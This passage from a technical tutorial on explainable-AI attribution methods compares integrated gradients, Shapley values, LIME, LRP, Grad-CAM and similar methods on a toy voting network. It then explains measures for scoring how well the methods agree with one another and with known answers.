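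Software can only sample the path at a finite number of points. With the formula in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced the method, two steps give each vote 0.5, for a total of 1.5, and twenty steps give each vote 0.35, for a total of 1.05. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the exact value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is too far off.

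"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline with an output near zero and no signal, such as a black image. Voting data has no such baseline, because a zero is a vote for the other side. A baseline of 0.5 for each vote gives an output of 0.5, halfway between the two results, and scores of 1/6, but no vote in the data has that value. Expected gradients, a variant which averages over real examples as baselines, also gives 1/6 if the eight possible ballots are equally common, and all its baselines are valid inputs.

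### Methods that remove features

Occlusion needs only the model's outputs. It replaces a feature, or a patch of neighbouring features, and records the drop:

f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

When all three votes agree, removing one still leaves a majority, so occlusion returns (0, 0, 0). Removing two votes at once would change the result. Patch size also matters for photographs. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the occlusion map focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. A report should give the patch size, the distance between patches and the replacement value.

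To calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory, imagine adding the features one at a time in a random order, starting from the baseline. A feature's score is the average change in the output when it arrives. For d features this is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. In the voting network, only the second yes vote to arrive changes the result. Each voter comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each scores 1/3.

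The main setting is how to calculate v(S), because a model can't run with features missing. Sarpong and Commey list three choices. A single-reference value replaces the missing features with values from one baseline. An interventional value averages over replacements drawn from a reference distribution, regardless of the features that are present. A conditional value averages only over cases that match the features that are present. In the suppressor example, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, interventional Shapley values based on the training data are (3, −2), which makes the suppressor strong evidence against the outcome. The conditional values are (0.5, 0.5), which makes it half of the evidence for the outcome, because either feature alone leaves the target undecided and the two together determine it.

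Computing exact Shapley values for d features takes up to 2ᵈ feature combinations, which is manageable for ten features but impossible for an image. SHAP, the usual software, therefore includes several faster methods. KernelSHAP approximates the values by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of combinations, Gradient SHAP approximates them by averaging gradients over several baselines, and TreeSHAP computes them exactly for models made of decision trees. Reporting only "SHAP" doesn't identify which method was used.

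To fit its linear model g, LIME switches random sets of features off, records the outputs and minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

Here z records which features are on, π(z) gives more weight to versions closer to the input, and Ω penalises complicated models. The attributions are the coefficients of g. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) describes SHAP as a linear model of the same form, and the two methods differ in how they compute the coefficients.

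With no penalty and equal weights on all eight ballots, LIME gives each vote 1/2. If the weights fall off steeply with distance, the scores approach 0, because every ballot one step away still has a yes majority. KernelSHAP's weights give 1/3. A report of LIME results should therefore state the weighting function, the number and type of samples, the penalty and the random seed. For images, it should also state how the software divides the picture into regions.

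Ancona and colleagues generalise completeness to a property called Sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n features to add up to the change in output from removing all n together. Occlusion satisfies it for n = 1, and integrated gradients satisfies it when n is the total number of features. They prove that none of the methods they analyse can satisfy it for every n unless the model is linear. In the voting network, for example, removing one, two or three votes lowers the output by 0, 1 and 1 respectively. If each vote has the score c, Sensitivity-n would require c = 0, 2c = 1 and 3c = 1, which cannot all be true.

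### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the neurons that produced it, then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among that neuron's inputs, and so on back to the features. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can meet.

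Suppose neuron k receives the activation aᵢ from neuron i through the weight wᵢₖ and has the bias bₖ, a constant that training adds to its input. Its total input is zₖ = Σ aᵢwᵢₖ + bₖ. The basic rule passes relevance back in proportion to what each neuron supplied:

Rᵢ←ₖ = (aᵢwᵢₖ / zₖ) × Rₖ

For the unanimous vote, the pass begins with the output, f = h₁ − h₂ = 2 − 1 = 1. Each neuron receives a relevance equal to its contribution to the output, which is 2 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. These relevances add up to the output.

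Next, h₁ divides its relevance of 2 among its inputs. Its total input was 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so each vote contributed half the total and receives 1. The bias contributed minus half and receives −1. For h₂, which has a relevance of −1, the total input was 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. Each vote's contribution equals that total, so each vote receives 1 × (−1) = −1, and the bias receives −2 × (−1) = 2.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Bias | Total |
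|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance from h₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Relevance from h₂ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total relevance is conserved, but the biases have absorbed all of it, so the heatmap is blank. This follows from the LRP rule, under which, as Bach and colleagues state, the inputs of neuron k receive only the fraction 1 − bₖ/zₖ of its relevance. The features' scores therefore satisfy completeness only if the biases are zero or a further step returns the biases' share to the features, although Sarpong and Commey say that LRP satisfies completeness by construction.

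Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias's share among the inputs. Redistributing it equally gives each vote 1/3. Leaving the biases out of zₖ has the same effect here. Two programs implementing "basic LRP" can therefore return different maps for the same prediction, one blank and the other uniformly bright.

The treatment of biases also affects a well-known objection to LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues show two networks that always produce the same output but have different LRP scores:

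ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks return 1 at the input (3, 1). If the denominators leave out the biases, the basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. If they include the biases, it gives (3, −1) for both networks. The objection is sound for the version without biases in the denominators, but this example does not count against the version that includes them.

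Another weakness of the basic rule is that the scores become huge when zₖ is close to zero. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to zₖ, or subtracting it if zₖ is negative. The added term also absorbs relevance. With ε = 1 in every layer, each vote in the example scores 1/12, while the ε terms take 7/12 of the output and the biases take 1/6. This value is not unrealistic, since *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used ε = 1 in its network's final layer.

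The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative inputs separately:

Rᵢ←ₖ = [α (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ / zₖ⁺ + β (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻ / zₖ⁻] × Rₖ, with α + β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts, and each bias counts toward zₖ⁺ or zₖ⁻. With α = 1 and β = 0, relevance follows only the positive inputs, so all of it goes through h₁ and each vote scores 1/3. With α = 2 and β = −1, each vote scores 2/3 and the biases receive −1. *Feature salience* used this setting, the default in Zennit, an LRP program. Montavon and colleagues write the same rule with a minus sign before β, so that α − β = 1, and their "α = 2, β = 1" means the same as "α = 2, β = −1" in Bach and colleagues' notation. A report should therefore give the formula as well as the two numbers.

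Practitioners often apply a different rule to each type of layer. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 worked well on one image classifier, while α = 1 was more stable on a deeper one. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the epsilon rule works well for text, and the alpha-beta rule is better suited to the convolutional layers of image networks. Pooling layers, which summarise groups of neurons, also need a rule. When a pooling layer keeps only the largest activation, Bach and colleagues assign all the relevance to the neuron with that activation, whereas Montavon and colleagues divide it among the neurons in proportion to their activations.

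### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient but discards negative values each time the calculation passes back through a ReLU. In the voting network, it discards the slope of −1 arriving at h₂ and keeps the slope of 1 arriving at h₁, which gives (1, 1, 1). This result differs from the sensitivity, which is 0, and does not divide up the output. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps in their comparison but tended to fail on images with a uniform background, which many synthetic datasets have. Its maps also change little when random weights replace the trained ones, a problem discussed in a later section.

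Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of smaller grids called feature maps. It gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight αₖ, the average slope of the output with respect to the values in that map. The result is

ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ),

which the software enlarges to the size of the image. The voting network has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM can't explain it. A map with just two positions shows what averaging can do. Let the values be 2 and 1 and the slopes 1 and −1. The average slope is 0, so the heatmap is blank. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies position by position, gives 2 and −1.

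Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes evidence against the class, and enlarging its small grid cannot recover detail. If a 7 × 7 grid covers a 224 × 224 image, each value stands for 1,024 pixels. Grad-CAM can therefore show roughly where a planted object is, but not whether the network uses every pixel of it. Its essential settings are the layer and the enlargement method.

Here are the scores for the unanimous vote:

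| Score for each vote | Methods |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gradient; gradient times input; occlusion; basic LRP with biases |
| 1/12 | Epsilon LRP, ε = 1 |
| 0.11 | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 |
| 1/6 | Integrated gradients, baseline 0.5 |
| 1/3 | Integrated gradients and Shapley values, baseline 0; alpha-beta LRP, α = 1; basic LRP without biases |
| 1/2 | LIME, equal weights |
| 2/3 | Alpha-beta LRP, α = 2 |
| 1 | Guided backpropagation |

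Four methods return a blank map even though the network is perfect and every vote is relevant. If software scales each map to its own maximum, the maps from all the other methods look identical.

### Methods that must agree

Some of the agreement in this table was inevitable. Take a linear model, f = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, and a baseline of zero:

- Gradient times input: the slope is wᵢ, so the score is wᵢxᵢ.
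- Integrated gradients: the slope is wᵢ everywhere on the path, so its average is wᵢ and the score is again wᵢxᵢ.
- Occlusion: setting xᵢ to zero removes exactly wᵢxᵢ from the output.
- Shapley values: adding feature i raises the output by wᵢxᵢ whichever features came before it, so the average is also wᵢxᵢ.

With any other baseline, the last three become wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and still agree with one another, but gradient times input does not change.

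Ancona and colleagues proved the result for the first three methods and for epsilon LRP. They also observed it in a shallow network for classifying film reviews, where all the methods they tested were equivalent. The network behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing independently of its context.

A similar argument applies to the additive datasets of the previous section, in which each feature has its own term hᵢ(xᵢ). If the model has learned the function exactly and the terms are differentiable, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all return hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(x′ᵢ). Agreement among these three methods on such a dataset therefore shows only that the model is additive and the software works. Gradient times input can still differ, as it did for the squared term earlier.

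The other important equivalence needs no linear model. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved that basic LRP is the same as gradient times input in networks built from ReLUs and max-pooling. Their proof works backwards from the output. Suppose that the relevance of neuron k equals its activation times the slope of the output with respect to it, Rₖ = aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ. This is true of the output itself, whose slope is 1. The basic rule then gives neuron i in the layer below

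Rᵢ = Σ (aᵢwᵢₖ / zₖ) × aₖ × ∂f/∂aₖ = aᵢ × Σ wᵢₖ × (aₖ / zₖ) × ∂f/∂aₖ.

For a ReLU, the ratio aₖ/zₖ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, which is the ReLU's slope. By the chain rule, the sum is the slope of the output with respect to aᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ. Repeating this step back to the input gives each feature a relevance of xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The proof of this equivalence also covers networks with biases, as long as zₖ includes them, although Sarpong and Commey say the equivalence fails for such networks. Kindermans and colleagues treat each bias as an extra input that is always 1. The voting network has biases, and both methods return zeros for it. Without biases, the scores from either method add up to the whole output.

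Other activation functions break the equivalence. A sigmoid returns about 0.5 when its input is 0.01, so the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the slope at that point is about 0.25. In experiments by Ancona and colleagues, epsilon LRP failed to produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoids.

Two heatmaps from equivalent methods are one piece of evidence. If a comparison includes gradient times input, basic LRP and epsilon LRP with a tiny ε on a ReLU network, their agreement is not evidence that the shared answer is faithful, because they would agree just as well if it were misleading. A majority vote among methods would also count the same calculation three times.

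The same method can appear under different names. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which compares methods on language models, notes that researchers who study the inner workings of networks rediscovered gradient times input and named it attribution patching. This method also equals integrated gradients with a single step. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that uses a baseline, is a less obvious near-duplicate of integrated gradients, which it approximates in one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between the two, except in networks that multiply signals together.

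Equivalences between explanation methods are useful for testing software. Before comparing the methods, an experimenter can run each one on a small linear model and check that the contributions match. On a ReLU network, a difference between gradient times input and basic LRP indicates a programming error or a different treatment of biases.

### Which methods to include

Most of these methods are still in use in 2026, often through toolkits such as Captum. *Feature salience* tested deconvolution (a close relative of guided backpropagation), integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two forms of LRP. *Learning to Explain* (2026) compared a new method with thirteen existing ones on text, including SHAP, integrated gradients and a form of LRP. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes integrated gradients as widely used and warns that SHAP can require too much computation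 for long texts.

Explaining language models also requires variants that can handle attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words. Attention multiplies signals, so the equivalence for ReLU networks does not hold. For f = x₁x₂, gradient times input gives x₁x₂ to each feature, which counts the product twice. AttnLRP, one of the methods in *Matryoshka attribution*, uses a "half rule" for some of these products.

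A good selection covers different questions instead of collecting names. Four methods are enough for most clean datasets:

- the signed gradient, for sensitivity;
- occlusion, for the effect of removing one feature;
- exact Shapley values if there are few features, or integrated gradients if there are many, for dividing the whole output;
- alpha-beta LRP, for a propagation rule that does not reduce to gradient times input.

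Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and LIME are worth adding if the intended users rely on them. Guided backpropagation measures neither sensitivity nor contribution, so the only obvious known answer to check it against is which features should have nonzero scores.

### Settings to share and settings to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between explanation methods is informative about the model only if the methods share choices such as the baseline, the path and the way of removing features. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects those choices. This is a good rule for methods that estimate the same quantity, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. It can't apply to the gradient, which has no baseline, so the gradient needs its own known answer.

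All methods should explain the same output. For a classifier, this can be the raw score for a class or the probability calculated from it. A heatmap of a probability mixes evidence for one class with evidence against the others, as in the hand-built colour network. Kindermans and colleagues began their explanations from the raw score, which is the simpler choice.

All methods that use a baseline should use the same one, and a report should give it both in the original units, such as "black" or "a no vote", and in the scaled units that the network receives. If the comparison includes gradient times input, the common baseline has to be zero, or the experimenter can multiply the gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ instead of xᵢ.

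The scores must also have the same resolution. A colour pixel has three inputs, and Ancona and colleagues summed the three scores to get one per pixel. For text, they summed the scores of the 32 numbers that represented each word, and occlusion removed all 32 at once. When comparing Grad-CAM with a pixel-level method, averaging the finer map over the coarser grid is safer than enlarging the coarse map, because enlarging adds detail that Grad-CAM did not produce.

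A pixel's colour scores should be summed before taking the absolute value. If the three colours score 2, −2 and 0, the pixel's total is 0, but the sum of the absolute values is 4. Both calculations are valid, but their results are not comparable.

Some methods can't return negative scores, including the absolute gradient, Grad-CAM and, for a positive output, alpha-beta LRP with α = 1. The fairest approach is to compare the signed methods first, and then compare all methods using only their positive scores. Taking absolute values instead would make evidence against the result look like support for it. However, when a gradient map is compared with an absolute gradient map, taking its absolute value is the natural choice.

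| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Settings to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One backward pass | Signed slopes | Signed, absolute or squared |
| SmoothGrad | n backward passes | Averaged slopes | σ, n, seed, when absolute values apply |
| Gradient times input | One backward pass | Signed contributions, approximate | Encoding of zero |
| Integrated gradients | 20–300 or more backward passes | Signed contributions, complete | Baseline, steps, error in the total |
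| LRP | One backward pass with special rules | Relevance, usually signed | Rule for each layer, ε, α, β, biases, pooling |
| Guided backpropagation | One altered backward pass | Signed scores, no fixed unit | Which ReLUs it alters |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their slopes | Coarse map, no negatives | Layer, enlargement |
| Occlusion | One output per patch | Signed changes | Patch size, spacing, replacement |
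| Shapley values | Up to 2ᵈ outputs | Signed contributions, complete if exact | v(S), reference data, estimator, samples, seed |
| LIME | Outputs for many altered inputs | Signed coefficients | Regions, replacement, weighting, penalty, samples, seed |

Researchers should also report their display settings, but measure agreement using the scores from before those settings are applied. For example, Smilkov and colleagues cap scores at the 99th percentile because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

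The experimenter should fix all these settings before looking at the known answer. Montavon and colleagues suggest choosing LRP rules by pixel-flipping, a quality test that removes pixels in order of relevance and measures how quickly the class score falls. This is sensible when LRP is the only method in use. If the same test is then used to rank several methods, LRP has an advantage unless the experimenter tunes every other method the same way and uses new data for the final ranking.

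## Measuring agreement between methods and with the known answer

After fixing the settings, the experimenter has one list of scores from each method and can use the same formulas to compare the lists with one another or with the known answer. The choice of formula can change which of two methods looks better.

### Eight measures and one example

Krishna, Han and colleagues define six measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based on what data scientists told them they look for. Four of these use only the top k features, meaning the k features with the largest scores regardless of sign:

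- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that both explanations share.
- Rank agreement is the fraction that they share and put in the same position.
- Sign agreement is the fraction that they share and give the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement is the fraction that they share with both the same position and the same sign.

Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement use any set of n features the user chooses, including all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two explanations. It is 1 when the explanations rank the features in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

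None of the six uses the scores themselves once the features are in order. Two other common measures do:

Pearson correlation = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

cosine similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² Σbᵢ²)

Here a and b are the two lists of scores, and ā and b̄ are their means.

At an input where every feature is 1, the model f = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ has known contributions of (4, −3, 2, 1) against a baseline of zero. Suppose method A returns (3, −4, 1, 2) and method B returns (4, 3, 2, 1). The table compares each method with the known answer, using k = 2 and ranking features by size. The last column gives the average result for random scores that are equally likely to be positive or negative.

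| Measure | Method A | Method B | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Rank correlation | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0 |

Both methods find the top two features, but A swaps their order. B matches the known answer except that it drops the minus sign on the second feature, so it gets a perfect score on every measure that compares only the order of features by absolute value.

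Even "rank correlation" is ambiguous here. If we instead rank the features from most positive to most negative, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.4. The paper specifies ranking by size for the top k features but not for the two measures over chosen features, so anyone who uses those two measures should state which ranking they mean.

A is better for explaining what each feature contributed, because B shows the strongest evidence against the result as evidence for it. Both are equally useful for deciding which two features to look at first. Neither is accurate, since the scores should add up to 4, the output minus the output at the baseline, but A's add up to 2 and B's to 10. This completeness check would have revealed both errors without a known answer.

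Rank agreement is also harsh. A scores 0 despite picking the right two features, because each is one place away from its correct rank. Krishna and colleagues tried a weighted version that gives partial credit for nearby ranks. A would score 0.5 on this version, which also showed more agreement than the strict one in their own data.

### Why a mask cannot score clean data

Many tests on images use a mask, which marks the relevant pixels without recording how relevant each one is. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tested methods on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For that question, the mask covers the sphere. They use two scores:

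relevance mass accuracy = sum of the scores inside the mask / sum of all scores

relevance rank accuracy = number of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask / K,

where K is the number of pixels in the mask. If the mask covers 5% of the image, random positive scores get about 0.05 on both measures, so there is plenty of room to tell a good method from a bad one.

On clean data the mask covers the whole input, so the sum inside the mask is the sum of all scores, and the K highest-scoring pixels are all the pixels. Every method therefore gets 1 on both measures, even one that returns random numbers or puts its entire score on one pixel. The exception is a blank map, which has no mass accuracy because the formula divides zero by zero. Feature agreement is also always 1 when k equals the number of features.

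Mask scores are also limited to explanations with non-negative scores. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of reducing a pixel's three colour scores to one non-negative number and reported the best result for each method and measure. This is reasonable for finding a sphere, but it shows what each method can do when tuned on the known answer, which ordinary users don't have. Reducing the scores this way also discards their signs.

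The known answer for clean data therefore has to give the size and sign of each feature's contribution. Mamalakis and colleagues provide both in their sea-temperature data, and for each input they score a method by the correlation between its heatmap and the 458 known contributions. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which tests image networks on synthetic shapes, points out that evaluations often overlook the sign.

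### Ties and near-ties

Correlation is undefined when the known contributions are all equal. When all three voters in the hand-built network vote yes, each contributes 1/3 against a baseline of zero, so the Pearson and Spearman formulas both divide zero by zero. Cosine similarity is still defined, but it is 1 for any method that gives the votes equal positive scores, including guided backpropagation, which scores them (1, 1, 1). For majority votes it is better to report how much the three scores differ from one another and how far each is from 1/3.

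Ties among only some features cause subtler errors. Software often lists tied features in the order of the data file, so two methods that give many features a score of zero can seem to agree on how those features rank. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) leaves out features with a score of zero for this reason. Leaving them out would be a mistake on clean data, where every feature is relevant, because a zero may be the error the experimenter is looking for.

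Pairwise rank agreement can change with the order in which the features are listed. For each pair, the formula records "yes" if the feature listed first is more important and "no" otherwise, including when the two are tied. B's scores, (4, 3, 2, 1), give "yes" for every pair, while a blank map gives "no" for every pair because all its features are tied, so their agreement is 0. If the same features are listed in reverse order, B also gives "no" for every pair and the agreement is 1.

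Kendall's tau-b avoids this, and *MCIR* (2026), which proposes a new explanation method, uses it to compare whole rankings:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂))

C is the number of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, n₀ is the total number of pairs, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second explanations. The coefficient is undefined for a blank map because every pair is tied, so this failure can at least be detected.

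Near-ties are more common than exact ones. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method's scores rise from 0.01 to 0.06 over the first six words, and its score for "great" is 1.00. The other's fall from 0.06 to 0.01 over the same six words, and its score for "great" is 0.80. Kendall's coefficient is −0.43, which indicates disagreement, while the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

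They recommend Pearson correlation, citing results from two text classifiers where it was consistently higher than Kendall's coefficient. On film reviews, for example, the agreement between integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP was 0.94 by Pearson and 0.68 by Kendall. This supports the recommendation less than it appears to, because Kendall's coefficient is usually smaller even without near-ties. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of 0.41.

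Pearson correlation also has the opposite weakness, because one large score can dominate it. Without "great", the correlation in the example falls to −1. The order of "old" and "Japanese" hardly matters in a film review, but in clean data the small contributions are part of the known answer. The safest choice is to report both the Pearson correlation and a rank measure that treats very small differences as ties. A suitable tolerance for ties is how much a method's scores vary when it is rerun on the same input.

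### What random scores would achieve

A measure is hard to interpret without its chance level. If two explanations rank d features at random, their feature agreement averages k/d and their rank agreement averages 1/d. With random signs, sign agreement averages k/(2d).

For a dataset with seven features, Krishna and colleagues used k = 5. Random rankings then have an average feature agreement of 0.71 but an average rank agreement of only 0.14. Feature agreement can never fall below 0.6, because two sets of five out of seven features must share at least three. Krishna and colleagues still used one threshold for both measures, calling a disagreement non-trivial if the value is below 0.75. A feature agreement of 0.85 is well above that threshold, although it is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

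High correlations are also more likely to occur by chance when there are few features. With four features and independent, normally distributed scores, every Pearson correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Random scores would reach at least A's 0.95 about one time in 40, and at least B's 0.18 about four times in ten. A result from a single input with four features therefore means little, so experiments need many inputs.

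### Scaling and signs

Each measure is unaffected by some differences between explanations. Rank measures depend only on the order of the scores. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on their overall scale, so a method that doubles every contribution still gets 1. Pearson correlation doesn't depend on scale either, and it also stays the same when a constant is added to all the scores. In the three-feature function from the beginning, the contributions were (1, 1, 0) against a baseline of 0 and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) against a baseline of 0.5. Their Pearson correlation is exactly 1, even though x₃ is neutral in one and negative in the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.82.

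If two methods are meant to return the same quantity, the average absolute difference between their scores detects all of these errors, as long as nobody has rescaled the scores. Dividing each map by its largest absolute value preserves the signs but loses the units. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1, also common, is worse because it turns the known answer (4, −3, 2, 1) into (1, 0, 0.71, 0.57), which makes the second most influential feature look irrelevant.

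If a method cannot return both signs, its output should be compared with a known answer in a matching form. Mamalakis and colleagues scored alpha-beta LRP with α = 1 against two versions, one with the negative contributions set to zero and one with all contributions made positive. Reporting both scores is sensible because the first tests whether the method finds the supporting features and the second tests whether it finds the influential ones. In the four-feature example, taking absolute values for every method would raise B's correlation from 0.18 to 1 and lower A's from 0.95 to 0.6.

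### Correlated pixels

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and so do neighbouring points in the ocean. This affects the measurements in several ways.

Smooth heatmaps can match by chance. If a map had 458 independent points, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a correlation of 0.3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But if the map consists of broad patches and behaves like 20 independent points, the standard deviation is 0.23, and a correlation of 0.3 could easily arise by chance. An experimenter can find the real chance level by correlating each heatmap with the known answers for other inputs, which have the same smoothness. This also reveals whether a method returns nearly the same map every time and scores well only because some features are usually important.

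A network can also predict well while assigning the wrong contributions to correlated features, like the identical ones discussed earlier. This may partly explain why the sea-temperature network was so accurate while even the best heatmaps had an average correlation of only about 0.8 with the known answer. Mamalakis and colleagues note that the correlation could not be perfect because the network only approximates the true function. When they applied gradient times input to a linear regression that explained just 65% of the variation, the average correlation dropped to about 0.55. A score against the known answer therefore reflects errors in both the explanation method and the model.

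Summing the signed scores within small regions before comparing them reduces this problem, since moving credit between neighbours in the same region doesn't change the region's total. It also makes the result less sensitive to shifts of a pixel or two. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), for example, ranks the squares of a 16 × 16 grid instead of single pixels.

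Finally, correlation between features can make two methods disagree even when both are working correctly. *GRANITE* (2026) gives an example in which a feature, x₄, enters the model only through the term 2x₄. Filling in missing features interventionally gives a score based on that term alone. Filling them in conditionally adds a non-linear component because x₃ and x₄ are correlated, even though the term contains no interaction.

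### Averaging over inputs and over training runs

Averaging heatmaps before comparing them can hide almost all of the information in them. A feature that adds 1 to half the outputs and subtracts 1 from the other half has an average contribution of zero, so it looks irrelevant in the average map. It is better to calculate agreement for each input and then look at the whole distribution, as Mamalakis and colleagues did with histograms for 100,000 test inputs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* similarly ranks the regions within each image before averaging the ranks, so that a few images with extreme scores don't determine the result.

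Agreement measured on 100,000 inputs to one network still comes from a single training run. An experimenter who trains networks from several seeds should average the agreement over inputs within each network and report how much these averages vary between networks.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of retraining from the randomness in SHAP itself. It compared five runs with different training seeds, and five runs on one trained model with different samples of 100 background examples. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while SHAP's own sampling caused more on datasets with about 45,000 rows. On one of the larger datasets, a set of credit records, two runs on the same transformer network gave different top features 43% of the time.

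The results also depended on the measure. Practically no pairs of runs differed by more than a random reference when compared by the straight-line distance between their score lists, but up to 49% did when compared by the overlap of their top three features. This is partly because the reference for distance was the typical distance between two random divisions of a fixed total, which is easy to stay below. But the changes in the top feature are real, and they happen because many features have nearly equal scores.

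Stable results can also be inaccurate. Summarising the background examples with a clustering algorithm made SHAP's scores much more repeatable. But on the credit records, 78–90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from the list based on the full background data by more than the reference.

Changing the type of model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions and found that the rank correlation between their explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of pairs. The share was over 60% for a text dataset with 856 features and under 20% for a banknote dataset with four.

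### The agreement levels that Krishna and colleagues measured

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used four real datasets, so their results concern only agreement between methods.

The COMPAS dataset contains seven features about criminal defendants and a risk score to predict from them. For a neural network trained on this dataset, 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but agreement between these two groups was consistently weaker. The first group measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so much of the disagreement was to be expected.

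German Credit has twenty features about loan applicants, and agreement there was similar or lower. On both datasets, the methods disagreed about as much or more when explaining the neural network than when explaining logistic regression, and the results for a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model resembled each other. Only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain the two tree-based models, because the other methods need gradients, which tree models don't have.

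The paper suggests that explanations of complex models diverge because such models are harder to approximate. That may be true, but methods can differ even on logistic regression, because its gradient ranks the features in the same order for every applicant, while the features' contributions depend on the applicant's values. The German Credit network was only 64% accurate, and labelling every applicant a good risk would be about 70% accurate, so the network may have learned little worth explaining.

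The paper also suggests that more features make agreement less likely. For rank agreement, this is partly because the agreement expected by chance falls from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with twenty. In a further test on neural networks, however, rank correlation and pairwise agreement did not change drastically as the number of features rose from 7 to 128, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

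The paper gives more exact figures for text and images. The text model was an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time, trained to sort news items from the AG News dataset by topic. The image model was ResNet-18, a standard network for classifying photographs.

| Data and model | Comparison | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, LSTM | Rank agreement on the top 11 words, most pairs | Below 0.1 | About 0.02 |
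| AG News, LSTM | Feature agreement on the top 11 words, gradient and gradient times input | 0.61 | About 0.25 |
| AG News, LSTM | Average rank correlation of LIME with the other methods | 0.27 | 0 |
| AG News, LSTM | Average rank correlation of KernelSHAP with the other methods | 0.11 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Rank correlation of LIME and KernelSHAP on image segments | 0.90 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Signed rank agreement of LIME and KernelSHAP on image segments | 0.82 | Depends on the number of segments |
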